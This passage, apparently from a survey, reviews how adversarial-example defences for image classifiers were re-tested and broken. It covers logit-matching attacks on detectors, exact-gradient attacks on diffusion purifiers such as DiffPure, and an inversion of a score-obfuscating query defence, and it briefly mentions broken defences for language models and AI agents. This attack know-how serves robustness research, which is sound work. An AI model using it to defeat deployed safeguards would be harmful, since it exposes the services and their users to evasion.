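Roth and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, combining PGD with EOT so that the adversarial picture would withstand the noise. But they did not adapt it to the score that the detector computes. The attack still pushed the network's confidence as high as possible, so the detector could still recognise the unusual lead. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

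Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They chose a normal picture xₜ with a different label and looked for a perturbation that reproduces its logits:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

where z is the list of logits. The adversarial picture then has the same lead as a normal one, 8 in the example, instead of 0.1 or 40. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures. A more expensive version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When they added EOT to the new objective, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags normal pictures.

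The detector had learned to recognise two traits of existing attacks, much as the LID detector had. Tramèr and colleagues leave open the possibility that their attack would not work if the detector protected an adversarially trained network, because matching the logits of another picture is harder on such a network.

### What the counts can show

None of the three audits used a random sample. The 2018 audit comes closest to a fair count, because it covered a whole category of papers from one conference. The 2017 audit took the earliest detectors, which may have been the crudest. The 2020 audit's selection probably favoured weak defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose k-winners-take-all because it is designed to mask gradients, and *The Odds are Odd* because they thought it relied on a common misconception.

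The failure of all thirteen defences would not show that every published defence fails, even if the thirteen had been picked at random. If one published defence in five were as robust as claimed, a random sample of thirteen would still include none of the robust ones about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The variety of the thirteen is more informative than their number, because it makes it unlikely that the designers all made the same mistake.

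The audits also share authors. Nicholas Carlini was an author of all three and of the ensemble study, and Aleksander Mądry, whose group developed the adversarial training that survived in 2018, was an author of the 2020 audit. This overlap matters less because readers don't have to take the results on trust. The auditors released their attack code, and in 2020 they contacted the designers of all thirteen defences. All but one group replied, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

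The same pattern has since appeared outside image classification. In October 2025, researchers re-tested 12 defences for language models and fully or substantially broke all of them.

The auditors were some of the best attackers in the field, and a typical attacker might have failed, so the everyday risk may be lower than the audits suggest. But the designers had claimed robustness against anyone with full knowledge of the system. Expertise matters more for defences that nobody has audited, since their designers may lack the skill to find the flaws themselves.

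Software can replace some of that skill. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts of earlier ones and tunes them to each defence. On 24 defences, it matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and for ten of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. Adaptive attacks can therefore be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues had written that they could not be. The tool searches only among techniques that experts have already invented, so it could still fail against a defence that takes a new idea to break.

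## Re-tests of later purification defences

PixelDefend kept only 9% accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier together. One explanation is that its generative model, PixelCNN, modelled photographs too crudely, in which case a better model would make purification work. The other is that purification fails to remove most adversarial examples, however good the model is. Generative models have improved greatly since 2017, so re-tests of later purifiers help to decide between these explanations.

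### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defences that run an iterative computation on each new input before classifying it. Most of them purify the picture, and the others adjust values inside the classifier. Five of the nine sit on top of a classifier that adversarial training has already made robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their accuracies under attack were:

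| Defence | Claimed | Measured | Classifier alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (adds a differential-equation layer) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge defence | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

Four of the five defences did worse than the underlying classifier alone, and the fifth made no difference. Three of the gaps are only one or two points on about 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude only that none of the five helped.

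The anti-adversary defence changes each picture to make the classifier more confident in whatever label it already gives. This can't correct a wrong label, so the defended classifier has essentially the same adversarial examples as the undefended one. The extra confidence flattens the loss, which weakens attacks that rely on the loss. Croce and colleagues tried an attack that uses only the final label, and it was equally successful with and without the defence.

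Some designers had attacked the classifier alone and then passed the resulting images to the full defence. They used AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image when it fails. It fails on most images when the classifier is already robust, so most of the supposedly adversarial images were unchanged.

The other four defences protect classifiers with little or no robustness of their own. Three of them kept between 4% and 13% accuracy under attack, one of these at a budget of only 2/255. The exception was a purifier by Jongmin Yoon and colleagues that adds noise to the picture and removes it with a generative network. They had claimed 69.71% accuracy against an attack with BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with the identity. Croce and colleagues computed the real gradients, averaged them over 200 random purifications at each step, and measured 33.7%, compared with 0% for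 the classifier alone.

### How DiffPure purifies a picture

Yoon's purifier is a close relative of diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove random noise from pictures. A diffusion model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a realistic picture appears. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure, which works as follows:

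1. Mix the input x with random noise z, giving √α · x + √(1−α) · z.
2. Run the reverse process. At each small step, a network estimates which changes would make the noisy picture more probable. The process moves the picture slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10 the reverse process takes about 100 steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 of 256 brightness levels, about five times the 8 levels the attacker may use. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation while leaving enough of the picture for the model to reconstruct the rest.

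Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images steadily closer to that of clean ones. But too much noise destroys the information that determines the label, so DiffPure has to stop adding noise while the two distributions still differ. The proof does not show how many adversarial examples survive at that point.

Nie and colleagues claimed that DiffPure was 70.64% accurate under attack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra data. DiffPure's accuracy on clean images was 89.02%. They measured accuracy under attack on 512 images, using AutoAttack with 20 random purifications averaged at each step.

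### Why the gradients are hard to compute

To get the gradient of the whole system, an attacker has to backpropagate through every step of the reverse process. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists the obstacles as vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Backpropagation normally stores the network's internal values at every step, so 100 steps need about 100 times as much memory as one. Each purification run also uses different noise, so the attacker has to average several gradients, as in expectation over transformation.

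BPDA avoids the memory problem but is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under BPDA, more than under AutoAttack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to the large, structured changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean pictures. JPEG compression and simple blurring change pictures much less, so BPDA's approximation of the defence as an identity function is much more accurate for them.

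Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method. It treats the reverse process as a differential equation and finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the purified image, so the intermediate states don't have to be kept in memory. The gradient would be exact if both equations were solved perfectly, but the computer solves them in finite steps, and the resulting errors can make the gradient misleading.

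### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shortened purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so it fits in memory. The attacker computes gradients on the shortened purifier and tests the resulting picture on the full one. These gradients are also approximate, because they come from a slightly different purifier.

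Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 random purifications per step. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process. Under AutoAttack it was 63.60%, so the choice of attack also mattered. For GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers each reverse step towards the input, accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under PGD. Lee and Kim also measured 33.48% accuracy for Yoon's purifier, almost the same as Croce and colleagues had found with a different attack.

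Checkpointing made exact gradients practical. The attacker stores only the picture at each step of the reverse process, then works backwards, recomputing the network's internal values one step at a time. This roughly doubles the computing time but needs much less memory. With full gradients, *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% for DiffPure.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in all the earlier checkpointing implementations they examined. In some, rounding made the recomputed steps use slightly different times from the original ones. Others ignored one of the two routes by which GDMP's input affects its output. After fixing these problems, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% with an attack of only ten steps, scored on a single purification.

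Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also used exact gradients. They ran 100 attack steps on 510 pictures and saved the adversarial pictures, so that they could score the same pictures in several ways. The main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are:

| Test | Gradients | Purifications averaged per attack step | An attacked picture counts as broken if | Accuracy |
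|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | 20 | a single run is wrong | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | shortened process | 20 | a single run is wrong | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | 10 | any of 10 runs is wrong | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | 10 | the majority label of 10 runs is wrong | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | 20 | a single run is wrong | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | 20 | the average of 50 runs is wrong | 42.75% |

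Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others, and their sample of 256 pictures gives a margin of error of about 6 points. Their majority-vote figure and the two figures from Du's group are therefore compatible.

### One failure or a majority

The 17.19% and 39.45% figures come from the same defence under the same kind of attack, but the scoring differs. If DiffPure misclassifies an attacked picture in 20% of purifications, a test with a single run has a 20% chance of counting the picture as broken. The chance rises to 89% if one failure in ten runs is enough, and falls below 1% if at least six failures in ten are required. For a picture that fails 70% of the time, the three figures are 70%, almost 100% and 85%.

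Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that scoring a defence on a single run understates the danger, because an attacker can resubmit the same picture. This is a fair assumption for a spam filter, where a sender can easily try again. Kassis and colleagues point out that such an attacker may have far more than ten tries. A login system, however, might lock the attacker out after a few tries.

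Counting any failure is a strict test for a random defence, though. A clean picture with a 5% chance of error per run would fail at least once in ten runs about 40% of the time, even without an attack. Kassis and colleagues also checked ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first success, so a picture could go through as many as 1,000 purifications before it counted as robust. Du and colleagues object that recording the first success during an attack can overstate the attack's strength, because a lucky draw may not recur.

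Their own re-test shows how large this effect can be. *DiffAttack* reported that its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran that attack and re-scored its final pictures, accuracy was 55.49% on a single run and 61.57% when they averaged 50 runs. Averaging helped the defence here but slightly hurt it against Du and colleagues' own attack, because averaging makes each picture's more common outcome nearly certain. A weak attack leaves many pictures that are misclassified less than half the time, which averaging corrects, while a strong attack pushes more of them past the halfway point.

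A majority vote or an average therefore better measures what the purifier can do, provided that the deployed system also purifies each picture many times. If it purifies only once, attackers who can retry face something closer to the 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues recommend that anyone using diffusion purification take a majority vote.

Wang and colleagues also argued that averaging gradients over many purifications misleads the attacker, so they designed their attack, DiffHammer, to concentrate on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues found that this helped little once the gradients were correct. Under majority vote, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28%, compared with 39.45% under the standard attack, a difference of three pictures. Against GDMP, DiffHammer did worse than the standard attack, leaving accuracy at 25.39% instead of 16.8%.

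### Claims that collapsed and claims still untested

Exact gradients did much more damage to some other purifiers. One of them, by Mitch Hill and colleagues, takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards pictures that are probable under an energy-based model, which gives each picture a single number that is lower for more probable pictures. Hill and colleagues had claimed 54.90% accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues, including Hill, measured 6.08% with exact gradients when averaging 50 runs.

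The re-test attacked a copy of the defence that had been retrained with a smoother activation function. Retraining could have weakened the defence, but the copy still scored 49.8% under BPDA, so retraining explains only a small part of the fall. The purifier was random and very deep, but neither property protected it once the attacker could follow the gradient.

MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% accuracy at 8/255, the highest figure among these re-tested purifiers and higher than DiffPure's accuracy on clean pictures. It builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't keep by default. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original test therefore had no meaningful gradients. They restored the missing gradient, used 128 purifications for both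 the attack and the scoring, and measured 25.78% accuracy by majority vote. Accuracy was 2.73% when a single misclassified purification counted as a failure.

Some newer purifiers are still evaluated with weak attacks. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests a deterministic purifier with an attack on the classifier alone and with BPDA. Du and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under BPDA, about twice its accuracy under exact gradients, so a good score against BPDA is weak evidence of robustness for a purifier that might also be far from the identity.

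*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) runs much better tests. It applies purifiers to the screenshots that AI agents read, such as pages of a web shop, and attacks most of the purifiers with exact gradients averaged over the noise. It also tries a longer attack with an extra restart, which lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. Even a score from exact gradients can therefore be too high if the attack stops early.

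### Smooth changes that noise does not hide

Kassis and colleagues thought DiffPure's remaining accuracy under majority vote came from its randomness, which hides changes to individual pixels. They therefore made an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together. It passes the picture through a series of small smoothing filters, with separate weights at each pixel, and adjusts the weights until the classifier fails.

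A rough calculation shows why this should work. DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels at each pixel, which easily hides a change of 8 levels. Averaging over a patch of 8 × 8 pixels reduces independent noise to about 5 levels but leaves a shift of 8 levels across the whole patch unchanged. A purifier that preserves large shapes and colours tends to preserve such a shift too.

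The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, under a majority vote of 128 purifications, and to 0% on ImageNet. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did not help, and accuracy was 0.78%.

The attack limits a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to the original and altered pictures, instead of keeping the changes within 8/255, so the result doesn't refute any accuracy claimed at 8/255. But Nie and colleagues had also presented DiffPure as a defence against unseen kinds of attack, which they considered its main advantage over adversarial training, and the result counts heavily against that claim. It is less certain that people would fail to notice the changes, because Kassis and colleagues took their LPIPS limit from earlier work and show sample pictures, but did not run a study with viewers.

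*TARO* (2026) ran the same attack on a version of DiffPure and also measured 0.0%. It reports that TARO, its own diffusion purifier, holds up substantially better, including against pictures made to fool DiffPure. That is a more demanding test than most designers attempt, but attacks by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

### What DiffPure keeps

At 8/255, DiffPure still classifies about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly in the two tests that combine exact gradients with voting or averaging. That is far above PixelDefend's 9% but well below the 65% that adversarial training achieved in the comparison by Nie's group, so DiffPure's claimed lead of 5 points over adversarial training has become a deficit of more than 20. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34% for two classifiers, where Nie and colleagues had claimed 40.93% and 44.39%. Du's group tested only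 100 ImageNet pictures, so the drop for the second classifier is barely outside the margin of error.

The claims for ℓ2 perturbations have held up better. DiffPure's claimed accuracy was 78.58% with a budget of 0.5. Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, and Du and colleagues measured 77.65% when averaging 50 runs. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is much tighter than allowing a change of 8/255 in every pixel, and the noise may actually drown out such small perturbations. Some robustness certificates are also based on adding noise and taking a vote, and the section on theory covers them.

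The accuracy that survives is expensive. Averaging 50 purifications of 100 steps each takes 5,000 passes through the diffusion network for one small picture.

Kassis and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that purification fails because the attacker can control it. DiffPure is supposed to return only natural pictures, but the network that guides the reverse process has weaknesses of its own. They prove that following the gradient back through the purifier changes the distribution of its outputs in the attacker's favour. The proof explains why an ordinary gradient attack needs no special additions, but not how far the attacker can get within a given budget. Under majority vote at 8/255, the attack still failed on nearly two in five pictures.

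Measurements in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also suggest that purifiers rarely restore the original picture from an adversarial one. More often, they smooth the perturbation so that its effect on the classifier is weaker and more consistent. That would explain a partial gain in accuracy, since a weakened perturbation still fools the classifier on some pictures but not all.

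It is harder to tell how much of the gain over PixelDefend comes from the better generative model, because DiffPure also adds far more noise. Nie and colleagues found that removing the randomness from the reverse process cut accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%, and took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. But later attacks brought the random version down to about the same level, so much of the 31-point gap probably came from an attack that handled randomness badly. The 39.86% is also only an upper limit on the non-random version's robust accuracy, because Nie's group measured it with AutoAttack rather than the stronger later attacks.

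## Tests with restricted attackers: competitions, query limits and deployed systems

The attacks on PixelDefend, DiffPure and most of the other defences used full knowledge of how the defence worked. Someone trying to get a picture past a commercial filter usually knows much less. They may not know which defence is running, and the service may block them after a few dozen attempts. An adversarial example they can't find is useless to them. If most attackers are this limited, a defence that only hides errors could still prevent most of the harm, often with little effort and without retraining the classifier.

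### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain tested defences against restricted attackers in a competition at NIPS 2017, the conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) argues that a contest between independent teams simulates real security much better than a designer's own tests do. Teams entered 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished pictures similar to those in ImageNet, then ran the defences on the altered pictures. Each batch of 100 pictures had a random budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels, and each attack had 500 seconds to process a batch.

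The attacks could not query the defences, so they had to rely on examples made on other models. According to Kurakin and colleagues, anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100% of such examples also fool another model, depending on the models and data. The winning untargeted attack fooled eight networks at once by targeting a weighted average of their logits. It also carried part of each step's gradient over to the next, which made it less likely to settle on a change that worked only on those eight. On average, it made the defences misclassify 78% of images.

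The same team, from Tsinghua University, won the defence track with the high-level guided denoiser. This is a network that estimates the adversarial perturbation and subtracts it from the picture. Training minimises

L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

where x is the clean picture, x̂ is the denoised one and f gives the classifier's activations at a late layer. Comparing activations instead of pixels penalises any leftover perturbation that still affects the classifier, however small it looks. For the competition, the team trained on 14 kinds of attack and averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, as *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) explains.

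| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Entry by Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The baseline was a network from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), trained on adversarial examples generated using several other models. Most of the final defences built on this network.

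The ranking used average accuracy, which gives weak attacks as much weight as strong ones. Judging by the scores, 145 attacks counted towards the average, and many of them were targeted. The best targeted attack produced its chosen label only 40% of the time. One attack, made without any access to the winning denoiser, reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. If the organisers had ranked defences by their worst result, the entry in 24th place would have won.

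The average is still a fair measure for an attacker who gets one blind attempt, because that attacker can't tell which of the 145 attacks will work. But an attacker who can see whether a picture got through can try several attacks and keep the best.

### The denoiser under a full attack

Uesato and colleagues replicated the denoiser on ImageNet and let attacks change each pixel by up to 2 levels. With the denoiser in place, the classifier was 75% accurate on adversarial examples made against the undefended classifier, which is how the denoiser's designers had run their "white-box" test. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

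The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, so PGD could attack the whole pipeline as one longer network, without needing BPDA or random steps. The denoiser had learned to remove the perturbations that attacks on undefended classifiers produce, but an attack on the full pipeline produces different ones. A defence can therefore look robust without masking any gradients if nobody has used them in an attack.

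Uesato and colleagues nevertheless count the denoiser and ensemble adversarial training as real progress against attackers with no access to the model. The 0% figure doesn't contradict the competition result, because it applies to a different threat model.

The 2018 competition gave attackers more information by letting them query the models repeatedly and see the predicted label. The organisers kept testing attacks against the current five best models. More than 60 teams took part. *Guessing Smart* (2018), citing personal correspondence, reports that most of the winning models used variations of ensemble adversarial training, while denoisers were "notably absent". This suggests the denoiser's advantage depended on attackers having no feedback. Teams may also have avoided denoisers because Uesato and colleagues had already shown how to break one.

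### Attacks that use returned scores

Many online services return a score for each label as well as the predicted label. A score-based query attack uses these scores to try to push the margin (the correct label's score minus the highest other score) below zero. In the simplest version, the attacker makes a random change to the input, queries the model and keeps the change if the margin has fallen. Square Attack does this with square patches. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, it succeeded on 99% of pictures after an average of 112 queries.

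A defender can interfere with an attack by changing the scores but not the label. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope within each one. With τ = 6, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2, so the attacker sees progress as a setback. An attacker who knows this can look for changes that raise the reported margin instead. AAA also has a wavy version, meant to counter this, in which the reported margin rises with the true margin in some places and falls in others.

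Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated the wavy version by switching direction whenever the search stalled. Their own defence makes the reported margin jump between two lines. For a true margin L between 0 and τ, it reports one of

high: hτ + (1 − h)·L

low: hτ − h·L

and the choice alternates over very short stretches of L. The same pattern repeats in every interval of length τ. With their settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 4.0 appears as 0.6, 3.9 appears as 4.53 and 3.5 appears as 0.75. An attacker at 4.0 would reject both of the better pictures.

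Fu and colleagues claim that the defence outperforms earlier ones even under worst-case adaptive attacks. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with four versions of Square Attack, each limited to 2,500 queries. On one of their three networks, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, reversed slope | AAA, wavy | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
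| Standard | 1.6 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Switches direction when stalled | 5.9 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Sometimes accepts a worse picture | 36.4 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Accepts worse pictures less often over time | 58.1 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

The defence's lowest accuracy, 60.9%, came under an attack that only reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 58.1%. On the other two networks, the defence raised accuracy under the same attack from 61.5% to 66.3% and from 78.0% to 81.4%. An attack that can't break an undefended network is a poor test of a defended one, so these figures are not a credible worst case.

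An attacker can invert the formula, but none of the four versions does this. In the interval from 0 to 6, every "high" value is at least 1.8 and every "low" value is at most 1.8. A reported margin of 0.6 must therefore be a low value, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4.0. A reported 4.53 must be a high value, so the true margin is (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9. The same calculation works in every interval, even if the attacker doesn't know when the defence switches lines. Anyone who knows τ and h could recover nearly every margin from a single query and then run the standard attack, which left the undefended network at 1.6%.

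This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and heavy rounding of the scores would make the recovery less exact. A defender could also keep τ and h secret, but an attacker might estimate them by gradually changing a picture and recording where the reported margin jumps. An independent test should start with this attack.

Fu and colleagues also prove a bound that holds even with unlimited queries. It covers only attackers who accept a picture when the reported margin falls, so it does not apply to an attacker who first recovers the true margin.

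### Gradient Confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the reported probabilities by optimisation. If f is the true margin and f̃ is the reported one, their defence tries to

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩

while keeping the label unchanged and the total change to the probabilities below 0.5. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when the two slopes point in broadly opposite directions. The defence therefore tries to make the reported margin lead the attacker the wrong way.

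Javeri and colleagues claim that their defence achieves state-of-the-art robustness with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures, while adding about 15% to computing time. With 1,000 queries per picture, it cut Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71%. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, the rate fell from 97.90% to 33.83%, although the wavy version of AAA cut it further, to 26.74%.

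The measured slopes were less misleading than the defence was designed to make them. For ten ImageNet pictures, the average angle between the true and reported slopes ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. At any angle below 90°, a small enough step along the reported slope still lowers the true margin. At 50°, the step achieves about 64% of the best possible reduction. At the same angle, a random search with tiny steps wrongly keeps or rejects about 28% of changes, which should slow an attack but not stop it.

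Yet successful Square Attacks on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average with the defence, compared with 112 without it. If the defence had only slowed the search, successful attacks should have needed more queries. The attacks probably either succeeded almost at once or got stuck, and a better search might make progress where they got stuck.

The adaptive tests used two methods on the vision transformer. One averaged ten answers to the same query, as in expectation over transformation, and succeeded on 24.04% of pictures. But this defence is deterministic, so all ten answers are identical and nine of the queries are wasted. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls, and succeeded on 30.12%. The ordinary attack succeeded on 33.83%, more than either method, so neither adaptive test can show how well the defence withstands an attack adapted to it.

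A stronger test would allow more than 1,000 queries, try to reconstruct the original probabilities from the reported ones, and include attacks that use only the label. Neither of these 2026 defences changes any labels, so the classifier keeps the same adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not affect label-only attacks. Such attacks usually need more queries, but a service could force attackers to use them by not returning scores. Distorting the scores makes sense only if users need them and can tolerate the distortion.

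### What real attackers do

Evidence from deployed systems gives some support to the case for hiding vulnerabilities. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. A security company also supplied them with about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which its deep-learning detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

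Deployed classifiers also tend to have other protections around them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, whose early layers are designed to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so an attacker gets little of the immediate feedback that a query attack needs.

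These findings show that simple methods often work, which gives attackers good reason not to bother with gradients. They are weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. An adversarial page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would never have reached the analysts. Incident databases likewise miss attacks that nobody notices. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

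Reports of attacks on real systems also need careful interpretation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and puts attacks that academics carried out without malice in a separate category. These academic attacks show that an attack is possible, but not that any criminal wants to use it.

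*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see or query the model and network traffic must obey strict rules. It also cites Apruzzese's group for the lack of known cases. The argument is plausible for intrusion detection, but it applies less well to an image service that anyone can query.

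### Secrecy, transfer and the price of an attack

A defence that depends on secrecy can fail even if the model stays the same, because staff leave, code leaks and companies publish their methods. About two months after the competition closed, the Tsinghua team described its denoiser in a paper. A company would probably be more discreet, but it would need to keep the secret for as long as it used the defence.

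Transfer can also let an attacker succeed without knowing the secret. Kurakin and colleagues point out that defences based on gradient masking are highly vulnerable to adversarial examples made on another model. An attacker who can send queries can do better by training a substitute model on the target's answers. Distorting the target's scores doesn't prevent this, because its labels remain correct. Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that someone could try random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best.

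Making attacks require more resources may still deter attackers, but researchers disagree about how much this should count. Athalye and colleagues reject any artificial limit on the attacker's computing power. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so they think a defence should aim to increase the effort required. They see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

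Both positions are reasonable, but they support different claims. To show that a classifier is robust, a designer needs evidence that adaptive attacks stop finding new errors as their computing budget grows, or better still a certificate. To show that a defence deters attackers, the designer needs the price of the cheapest attack of any kind, including transfer attacks and label-only queries, and an estimate of what the attacker stands to gain. A success rate after 1,000 queries is not enough to support either claim. If each query cost a tenth of a cent, 1,000 would cost a dollar, although a limit on queries per account might be a much bigger obstacle.

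Queries are also a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human work.

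The effort an attack takes also depends on whether someone has already attacked the system. The first attack on a new defence may take an expert weeks, but once the attack code is public, later attackers need little more than computing time. A designer who claims deterrence would therefore need to estimate the effort of repeating an attack as well as the effort of inventing it.

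## Theory: what detection and purification can and cannot remove

The accuracy that a test reports depends on the attack as well as on the defence. Uesato and colleagues separate the two with a pair of definitions. The adversarial risk of a classifier with weights θ is its worst loss near each picture, averaged over all pictures:

L(θ) = E[ max ℓ(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Here E stands for the average over pictures x with true labels y. Nobody can compute the maximum for a large network. A researcher instead runs some attack f, which returns one altered picture f(x), and measures the surrogate risk:

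L̂(θ, f) = E[ ℓ(θ, f(x), y) ]

The surrogate risk can't exceed the adversarial risk, and the difference between them is the model's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a right label as 0, each risk is one minus an accuracy. In the replication by Uesato's group, PixelDefend's accuracy was 75% under the oblivious attack, so the surrogate risk was 0.25. The SPSA attack reduced accuracy to 10% or less, so the adversarial risk was at least 0.90. PixelDefend's obscurity to the oblivious attack was therefore at least 0.65.

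Obscurity depends on both the defence and the attack. The guided denoiser had an obscurity of 75 points to examples made on the undefended classifier, but almost none to PGD run on the whole pipeline. A model with low obscurity isn't necessarily robust. For an undefended network, PGD finds an error near almost every picture, so the network has almost no obscurity to PGD and an adversarial risk close to 1. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some efficient attack comes close to its true risk, and they urge designers to aim for this. If a model isn't transparent, nobody can tell whether attacks fail because the defence is strong or because the attacks are weak, and adversarial training lacks good examples.

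More computing time does not always make an oblivious attack as effective as an adaptive one. With unlimited time, the oblivious attack would find the worst-case image for the undefended classifier, but that image may not fool the defended one.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Obscurity only becomes visible once someone has built a better attack. For detectors, a theorem can give an earlier warning. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a detector as robust on a picture at distance ε if it meets two conditions. It must label the clean picture correctly, and it must either reject or correctly label every picture within ε. Tramèr proved that anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust on the same picture at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

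1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

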